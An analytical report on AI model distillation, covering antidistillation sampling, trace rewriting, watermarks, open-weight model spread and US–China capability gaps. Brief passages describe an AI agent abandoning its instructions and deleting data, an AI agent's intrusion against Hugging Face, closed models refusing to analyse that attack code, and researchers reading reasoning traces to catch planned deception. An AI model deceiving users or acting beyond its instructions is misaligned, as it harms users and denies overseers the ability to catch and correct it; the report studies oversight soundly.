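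Academic researchers have tried to let providers show a model's reasoning while making that reasoning poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani and colleagues, presents an influential early method that changes how the teacher model picks each token.

The provider doesn't know what student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. The method works as follows:

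1. The provider measures the proxy's error on some task, such as mathematics problems, and calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would increase the error fastest.
2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves the copy's weights a small distance, ε, in that direction. The copy is now slightly worse at the task.
3. For each token the teacher might write next, the provider compares the probabilities that the two proxies give it. A token that the damaged copy favours more than the original does is a harmful one to learn from, because training on it pushes a student towards the damaged copy.
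4. The teacher picks its next token from adjusted probabilities that favour the harmful tokens.

In symbols, let p(a) be the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) the original proxy's and q′(a) the damaged copy's. The penalty for a and the adjusted probability are:

Δ(a) = [log q′(a) − log q(a)] / ε

p̃(a) ∝ exp( log p(a) / τ + λ × Δ(a) )

The temperature τ works as it does in ordinary sampling, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is 0, the teacher generates text normally.

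Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "since" 39% and "banana" 1%, with τ at 1. If λ × Δ is 0 for "so" and 1 for the other two, the adjusted probabilities are about 36%, 63% and 2%. The teacher will now usually write "since", which is more harmful to a student but still makes sense. It will rarely write "banana", which has the same penalty score as "since" but was very unlikely to begin with. The method is meant to damage the student in this way without ruining the answer.

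*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling still makes the teacher's output worse as λ rises, although the student's performance falls faster. A provider could also spoil its traces by raising the temperature, which makes the text more random, but antidistillation sampling hurts the student much more for the same loss in the teacher's accuracy. Antidistillation sampling also requires extra computing because the provider has to run both proxies alongside the teacher.

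Accuracy alone understates how much these defences harm customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher may reach the right answer through strange or clumsy reasoning that customers don't want to read, and proposes also judging the defences by how fluent and useful the traces are.

Odd reasoning is also easier for a distiller to spot and throw away. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to avoid this by changing only a few influential parts of a trace and leaving the rest coherent. It treats the problem as a game between a provider that alters traces and a distiller that looks for alterations.

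A more serious weakness appears when the distiller continues training after imitation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with a Qwen teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion. The researchers made the teacher's traces harmful to train on at three strengths (λ = 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18). The defence broke easily when they trained the student on these traces and then applied reinforcement learning.

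This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards the student for correct answers, whatever flaws it has picked up. If the student can still solve even a few problems after imitation, it can learn from those successes. The models in this experiment were tiny by commercial standards, but Chinese developers already use reinforcement learning on their own models, so a defence that fails against it offers little protection from them.

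OpenAI's student models, by contrast, still did worse with summaries after some reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different models and amounts of training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing information from a trace is a stronger defence than distorting it.

### Rewriting the trace

A provider can also let the model reason normally and then alter the text before the customer sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a paper by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), compares several ways of doing this.

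In the instruction-based approach, a language model rewrites the reasoning trace to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. In the gradient-based approach, a program calculates which changes to the text would most increase the errors of a proxy student model.

Ma and colleagues found that students trained on the most effective rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge with up to ten choices per question. That is roughly what they would get by guessing. The researchers had prompted every model to state a final answer after its reasoning, so the low scores weren't simply due to missing answers.

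A version that replaced individual tokens was much weaker. It changed only 30 tokens per trace because changing more took too much computation. A more effective gradient-based version changed over 100 on average in tests on school mathematics problems.

Rewriting can reduce answer quality less than antidistillation sampling does, because it starts after the model has finished reasoning. The abstract of *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* even reports that the instruction-based approach improved the teacher's performance. But the provider has to pay for the rewriting, and the customer gets text that differs from the reasoning the model used.

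*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method meant to keep altered reasoning traces useful to people. A small separate model removes the teacher model's self-talk, such as remarks about stopping to check something, and changes the order of the intermediate conclusions. People can still find the important steps, but a student model, which learns the text in order, may learn to state a conclusion before the steps that support it. The method consistently disrupted distillation in the paper's tests.

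Rewriting the reasoning leaves the correct final answer in place, so a distiller can discard the altered reasoning, have its own model attempt the problem many times, and keep the attempts that reach the same answer. This takes more computing than copying a good trace, so rewriting may slow a distiller down without stopping it. The distiller's method works best where answers are easy to compare, as in mathematics.

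### Watermarks that pass into the student

A watermark can help to prove that distillation happened, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider puts a subtle pattern into its model's outputs, such as an unusual choice of words in response to certain questions. A student model trained on enough of these outputs picks up the pattern, and the provider can then look for it by querying the student.

Suppose ordinary models use a certain phrase in 1% of their answers to a set of test questions, and a suspected student uses it in 20 of 200 answers. An unrelated model would use it in about two of the 200 on average. The probability that it would use the phrase in 20 or more by chance is less than one in a trillion.

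Ma and colleagues built watermarks into their rewritten traces and detected them reliably in student models, with no false alarms. Detecting such a watermark in a real case would be valuable because it would connect the collected outputs to a particular released model.

A positive test would still leave some doubt about how the pattern got into the developer's model. The model could have picked it up by accident from AI answers on ordinary web pages, or from an open-weight model that someone else had distilled. The provider would have to show that the pattern was too strong, or too specific to one group of accounts, to have come from either source.

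Distillers can also try to remove a watermark by paraphrasing the outputs or by training the student further. A watermark that survives these attempts probably has to affect many outputs, which makes it easier for a distiller to find and more likely to annoy customers.

### What customers and researchers lose

Hidden reasoning also affects people who have no interest in training a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company charges them for every token of Claude's reasoning, even when it does not return the text.

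In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, Patrick (2026) describes trying, as a customer, to inspect the records of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He found a 600-character encrypted signature where he expected the reasoning. Getting the full text required an enterprise agreement. He warned other users to check this before promising anyone an audit trail, since they could record what the model did but not the reasoning behind it.

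O'Shei makes a similar complaint about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The trace often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and a person who sees it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important. O'Shei concedes that traces aren't always reliable, but a summary might leave out the one sentence that would have worried the reader.

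Hiding reasoning traces also hinders outside safety researchers, who read them to find out whether a model is planning to deceive its user or suspects it is being tested. Without a closed model's full reasoning, they depend on special access or on what the company reports. Other research is affected too. Interconnects notes that some prominent early work on reasoning models relied on Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

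Altered traces could be worse for these readers than hidden ones. Readers know a summary is incomplete, but a rewritten trace looks like a full record. An auditor might blame an accident on a step the model never took. A provider could limit the damage by altering only the traces it sends to suspected distillers, but then customers it wrongly suspected would get worse reasoning without knowing why.

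The providers reply that people could misuse full traces. Anthropic argues that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, and that people could use these models to cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI makes much the same argument about hacking skills. Anthropic accepts that preserved thinking forces some developers to update their software and that the classifier occasionally blocks legitimate requests, but it presents these as small burdens.

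This is a fairly good argument for hiding full traces from anonymous accounts. It is a weaker argument for hiding them from auditors and safety researchers, whose identities a provider can check and who need far fewer traces than a distiller does. Anthropic's enterprise agreements show that selective access is possible. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched o1.

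Even a very good defence at one company may only send distillers to a less protected model elsewhere. Xu reports that, for this reason, Anthropic urged other developers, platforms and inference providers to adopt similar measures. None of these measures can hide the reasoning of an open-weight model.

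## How released weights carry capability in both directions

Regional blocks, usage limits and hidden reasoning work only while the provider runs the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of them.

### What a download gives that an API does not

In June 2026, the US government ordered that foreign nationals have no access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. (The government later lifted the controls on Fable.)

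Nobody can switch off a model whose weights have been published, because other people hold copies. Users of the model-sharing website Hugging Face had posted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team had posted only 54 of these, so the other 28,477 would remain even if Alibaba deleted all its uploads.

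Users can also run a downloaded model privately. When an AI agent carried out a sustained intrusion against Hugging Face in 2026, the closed frontier models that staff first tried refused to analyse the attack code. Staff completed the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, so Zhipu could neither refuse the request nor read the code. A developer's licence may forbid some uses, but the developer has no logs that would show them.

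Some providers let API customers fine-tune a closed model, but only on the provider's servers and under its rules. Someone with the weights can change anything, including the safeguards. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the original avoided.

Open-weight models also make better teachers, because a distiller can use their full probabilities and reasoning traces. Moonshot's Kimi K3 produces about 160,000 probabilities at every step, one for each token in its vocabulary.

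### The hardware for one copy

To run a model at reasonable speed, its user has to fit the weights into the memory of the chips:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory for its weights, which fits within the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight Nvidia H100s. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for training, the same weights would need 2,000 gigabytes, so developers round them to fewer bits. This is called quantisation, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. AllThings.How's *Kimi K2.6* describes a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released at 4 bits.

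| Model | Parameters | Bits | Memory for weights | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 4 | 59 GB | one H100 (80 GB) |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | eight H100s (640 GB) |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | eight B300s (2,304 GB) |

The real files are slightly larger, and the server also needs memory for the text it is processing. But one copy can run on modest equipment. In January 2026 a developer ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Alpha Insights. The model generated 24 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

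K2.5 can run on a desk because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 sub-networks, or experts, and selects 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a token takes about 208 billion FLOP, compared with 5.6 trillion if K3 used all its parameters. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

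Serving millions of people, however, can take thousands of chips. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that its V3 and R1 service had used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, in 227 eight-chip servers, to process 608 billion input tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens in one day. In November 2026, a single DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion tokens in a week, or about 12 times as many per day, on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. At the 2025 rate of tokens per chip, that would take about 22,000 H800s, although the newer model is one of DeepSeek's small "Flash" versions and presumably needs fewer.

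A research institute or an army unit that wants a private copy therefore needs one server, while a company that wants to offer the same model to a whole country needs thousands.

### From the United States to China

The first important flow of weights came from Meta, which gave researchers its Llama model in February 2023. Somebody leaked the weights within about a week, and in July Meta published Llama 2 for commercial use. Llama's training data contained little Chinese text, so a Chinese team added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to the model's vocabulary and continued its training. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used only Llama's design for its Yi models and trained the weights from scratch, so it still had to pay for pretraining.

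Researchers linked to the Chinese military used Llama too. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and question answering. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation, but it could not stop them. Days later Meta changed its terms to let US defence agencies and contractors use Llama.

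ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence doesn't keep a published model out of military laboratories. It provides little evidence of a military advantage, because the team trained it on only about 100,000 dialogue records and its base model was already well behind the frontier.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, found that by May 2026 users had downloaded the smaller version 68.3 million times and the larger one 37.8 million times, each more than any other model in its size class. OpenAI had been blocking Chinese API traffic for a year by the time it released the models, but the block doesn't keep the weights out of China. Moonshot has probably used them, since US agencies list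 gpt-oss-20b among its teacher models.

Nobody knows how much Chinese developers use gpt-oss or Llama overall. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so many developers there get models from mirror sites or from Alibaba's own platform, ModelScope. They also now have less reason to want American weights. By Lambert and Brand's measures, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024.

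### From China outward

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. The French company Mistral led at first, then Meta with Llama 3. In late July 2025, Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads. The Chinese share of new derivatives (models fine-tuned or adapted from other models) rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

Most of this growth comes from Qwen. Alibaba said in August 2026 that people had downloaded its models over 3 billion times in six months and built more than 300,000 derivatives, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's own figures were lower, at 2,045 million downloads so far that year and 151,448 derivatives, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Some of the difference may be downloads from ModelScope. Qwen is far ahead even on the lower figures:

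| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Downloads in 2026, to August (Hugging Face) | Qwen: 2,045 million | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million |
| Derivatives by August 2026 (Hugging Face) | Qwen: 151,448 | Google: 82,506; Meta: about 58,000 |

(Hugging Face's count for part of one year exceeds Lambert and Brand's total for more than two. They left out several kinds of model, and downloads grew quickly after March.)

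A download is only a request for a file, however, and many of these requests come from automated tests. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million parameters, had 108 million downloads by May 2026, more than four times as many as R1. The totals show which models developers use by default, but they are weak evidence of how far frontier capability has spread.

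Derivatives are better evidence because each one shows that somebody decided to build on the model. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Scientists also often chose Chinese models, which made up 60.5% of open-weight use in research papers that used a single model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

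American companies also build on these models. *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen* names Airbnb, Perplexity and Nvidia as users of Qwen. Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. It switched to DeepSeek-V4 and cut the cost of running its models by 90%, according to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li 李, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review that draws on the founder's interview with NPR. The AI Wire reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese ones.

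The largest Chinese release so far is Kimi K3. Moonshot had published the trillion-parameter K2 in July 2025 and improved versions in 2026. It announced K3 in July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July, along with tools for running the model efficiently, as reported by Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described K3 as a rival to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. (The White House says that Moonshot copied Fable to make it, which Moonshot denies.)

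Alibaba's cloud division said K3 could run on servers with its own chips, and another company adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend 910C. Moonshot has not said which chips it used to train K3.

Few users will run K3 themselves. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites the hardware cost as the main obstacle, and Moonshot's API costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half the price of some American competitors. But a cloud company that can afford the servers may offer K3 to customers who can't, letting them use the model without dealing with Moonshot.

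### Do Chinese models carry most of the world's AI work?

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) states that Chinese open models now account for "the majority of global AI workloads". It cites a web article reporting that they had reached a 60% market share, a figure that probably comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, likewise gives OpenRouter's weekly total as the number of tokens processed by AI models worldwide.

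The claim holds on OpenRouter itself. The platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, and the six Chinese models in its top nine accounted for 111 trillion of them, or 53%. The other three, all American, had 9%. The rest went to lower-ranked models, which Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) does not break down by country.

But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures leave out companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 300 trillion a week. OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion a week at the time, and its volume a year later was still below Google's October 2025 figure. Developers who use a marketplace are also the most likely to shop around on price.

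Usage is different at Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, where open models of all nationalities handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to Long (龙) in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

The claim could still be true for a different reason. ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were processing over 50 trillion tokens a day, or 350 trillion a week, which was more than Google's October figure. Much of that comes from Chinese consumers and companies using a closed model at home, so it isn't evidence that open weights are taking over elsewhere. Nobody has published a worldwide count.

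### How distilled skills spread through published models

When a developer publishes a model that it distilled from a closed one, the copied skills pass to anyone who builds on it.

Qwen 3.5 may be an example. Anthropic says Claude's outputs helped train it, and Alibaba published weights for several versions in February 2026. The earliest Alibaba exchanges that Anthropic has counted came two months later, so if Anthropic is right, those outputs were collected earlier. A programmer in Brazil or Texas who fine-tunes Qwen 3.5 may then be using skills that came from Claude, perhaps without knowing it, and Anthropic has no account it could ban to stop this.

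Alibaba could get only text from Claude, but a developer distilling Qwen can train a model to match Qwen's full probabilities for each next token. This still can't recover anything that Qwen failed to learn from Claude.

DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models are a fully documented case of distillation by the teacher model's owner. Meta pretrained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the United States, and DeepSeek then trained it in China on reasoning traces from its own R1 model. People worldwide have downloaded the result 4.6 million times, and the 32-billion-parameter version based on Qwen 24.7 million times. An American company that uses the Llama version is using an American base model with Chinese reasoning training.

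These chains also make it harder to prove who distilled what. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk notes. Some of those Chinese models may have inherited the watermarks from another company's published model.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights, and why they might stop

A developer that is short of chips can't easily serve users worldwide from its own data centres. If it publishes the weights, foreign cloud companies will run the model on chips the developer may not be allowed to buy. The developer earns little or nothing from that use, but it gains users it could not have served. Foreign customers may also trust a Chinese model more if they can run it without sending data to China.

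DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave other reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and that openness wins respect and attracts talented people. Alibaba's free models bring customers to its cloud business, which it is expanding in Southeast Asia and Africa.

Chinese laboratories also save work by building on each other's designs. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Moonshot's K2 as a scaled-up version of DeepSeek's V3 architecture. Moonshot still had to pretrain K2 itself, but it could start from a design that was known to work.

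*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China, argues that openness speeds up foreign adoption and Chinese laboratories' own progress, and that wide use produces data for improving the models. Wide use produces this data mainly when people use a developer's own apps and API, since a company that runs Qwen on a private server sends nothing back to Alibaba.

The main commercial reason to stop releasing weights is that free models are hard to make money from. According to Hwang, Alibaba has kept its trillion-parameter model closed since September 2025 and did the same with Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni in 2026, although it had published Omni's predecessor. Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead and a key promoter of its open releases, resigned in March 2026, according to Willison. Alibaba has also said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open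 models. Yicai Global notes that Chinese companies still struggle to make money from their models' traffic because foreign competitors remain strong in the high-value tasks customers pay for.

The Chinese government may also restrict what companies can release. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would therefore apply to published weights but not to paid API access, which would push developers towards the closed business model that some already prefer.

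So far, officials have not used these powers to stop open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to an account linked to state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same account said that AI companies could carry on commercially "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available for download that month. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft is strictest on hacking and would ban exporting technology for generating malicious code. Models that are good at programming can usually do some of this, so a strict reading could cover most future frontier models.

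### Why American companies publish fewer of their best models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by selling access to models that are expensive to train. If one of them published its best model, any cloud company could sell access to it without paying to train it. Competitors could also distil it using full probabilities and reasoning traces, and the company could no longer suspend the model if it proved dangerous.

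Meta, for years the main American developer of open-weight models, lost ground after releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, according to Lambert and Brand.

Companies that earn their money from other products have more reason to publish their models. Nvidia and AMD each released over 200 open models in the first part of 2026, partly to show what their chips can do. Nvidia sells chips whether customers run its models or someone else's. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted in July 2026 with an open-weight model designed for customers to adapt. By August, Meta was publishing new open models again.

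Some of these releases have been popular. Six months after its launch, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age. American companies could plausibly win back many of the developers who now start with Qwen, but only by releasing open weights, which Chinese laboratories can download on the same day.

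## How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Chinese developers now have less need for American weights, so the debate over how much their progress depends on American AI is mostly about distillation. US agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' work, while several analysts consider it one aid among many. Both sides are trying to explain why the capability gap between the best US and Chinese models is so small.

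### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because a test that defeats every model in 2023 may be easy for all the leading ones by 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, gets around this by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that each model has one underlying capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s:

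expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. If D is 150 and s is 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12% and a model at 160 about 88%. A program fits C, D and s to all the known results at once, so models don't all need results on the same benchmarks, and results on four are enough to give a model a capability score.

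Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little less than a month of frontier progress.

By this measure the gap has narrowed, widened and narrowed again. SCSP estimated from Epoch's chart that the best US model was about 26 points ahead in September 2023, about 3 ahead in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 ahead by November 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, trailed Claude Fable 5 by 5 points (158 to 163).

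The US frontier has moved since then. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, 8 points above K3. In November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Differences of a few points are uncertain because Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive and its margins of error are wide. For example, it gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159.

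### From points to months

To express the gap in months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds the last leading US model that was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. R1 scored about 139 in January 2025, and the last US leader that was no better was OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier. Using this method, Epoch found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months.

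When scores rise quickly, a large gap in points can amount to only a few months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, but by only four months, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. But the top US score had just jumped from about 150 in early November 2025 to 159 in late April 2026, so a model well below the frontier matched what US companies had been selling a few months before.

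The US government's testers, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), usually find a larger gap. They calculate their own combined score by a similar statistical method. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at that point, though still behind the US leaders. In May 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated Zhipu's June model about level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

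The only test of K3 that CAISI has published measures hacking skills. Its partner in that test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

The most detailed estimate for K3 is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). The analyst worked from a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 and also used the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which K3 came within three points of Fable 5.

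| Source | Chinese or open models tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | about 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| UK AISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, general capability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, general capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |

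The spread comes partly from testing different models and partly from the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which Chinese labs have concentrated on, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's evaluation includes private tests that no developer can train for.

All these figures measure how long ago US companies had a model as good as the best Chinese one. Catching up with today's best US model may take longer. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Zhipu would match it almost nine months after its release, with a range of roughly 6.6 to 12.5 months.

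Even so, K3 surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Three months earlier, Stanford University's AI Index had called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), but the ECI and CAISI's tests still showed a gap.

### Why benchmarks may flatter a distilled model

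A distiller has good reason to copy the skills that well-known benchmarks test. Its model may then score close to the teacher's while lacking many of the teacher's other skills. Epoch says there is some evidence that open-weight developers optimise harder for benchmarks, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

K3's results are uneven. It came first in a ranking of front-end programming, where people compare web pages made by different models. But The Decoder reported that K3 scored only about 39% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some US models came close to 90%.

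Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking than the strongest US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest US models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

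The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the testers switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, while a distiller can query only the public versions, which refuse much of this work. Distillers also cannot see the models' hidden reasoning traces, which could explain the weakness in mathematics. But a laboratory that had never distilled anything and had concentrated on web programming would produce a similarly uneven model.

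CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on public tests and on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, so the results can be compared. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test (% score) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-style mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
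| SWE-bench Verified, software (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, software (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The Chinese models are almost level with the American ones on the public mathematics and science tests and far behind on PortBench. But nearly every model now does well on those public tests, so their scores would be close regardless of what each model was trained on. It is fairer to compare two software tests, the public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench, and to use odds (the success rate divided by the failure rate) instead of percentages, because some scores are near the top. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, which looks like a weakness in GLM-5.2 that didn't show up on the public test. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so PortBench gives only mixed support to the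 idea that Chinese scores are inflated.

### The case for distillation as the core

The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They said that distillation makes developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper, but did not estimate how much faster. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's counts of exchanges do not measure the speedup either. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated that distillation had halved a US lead of 12 to 18 months.

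The best argument that distillation has a large effect is the amount of text involved. In February, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3, an American open model Lambert worked on, was fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of examples.

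The later counts are far larger. On Lambert's assumption, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba from May to July 2026 would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of that must be the same files sent again, but if only a tenth was new text, Alibaba still collected about 8 to 19 times as much as the Olmo team used.

Distillation is also more useful to a company that is short of chips, because when a Chinese laboratory asks Claude to write or check training data, American data centres do the computing. Even Lambert, who is sceptical about distillation's overall effect, says that getting access to a blocked API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

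The timing of Chinese progress partly fits distillation as an explanation. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. The three agencies date Moonshot's campaign from at least mid-2025 and Alibaba's and MiniMax's from late 2025. But scaling01 did not consider this a good way to date the effect of distillation. A follower can see which directions have worked, the index tests skills that are easy to train for, and the comparison selected the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories.

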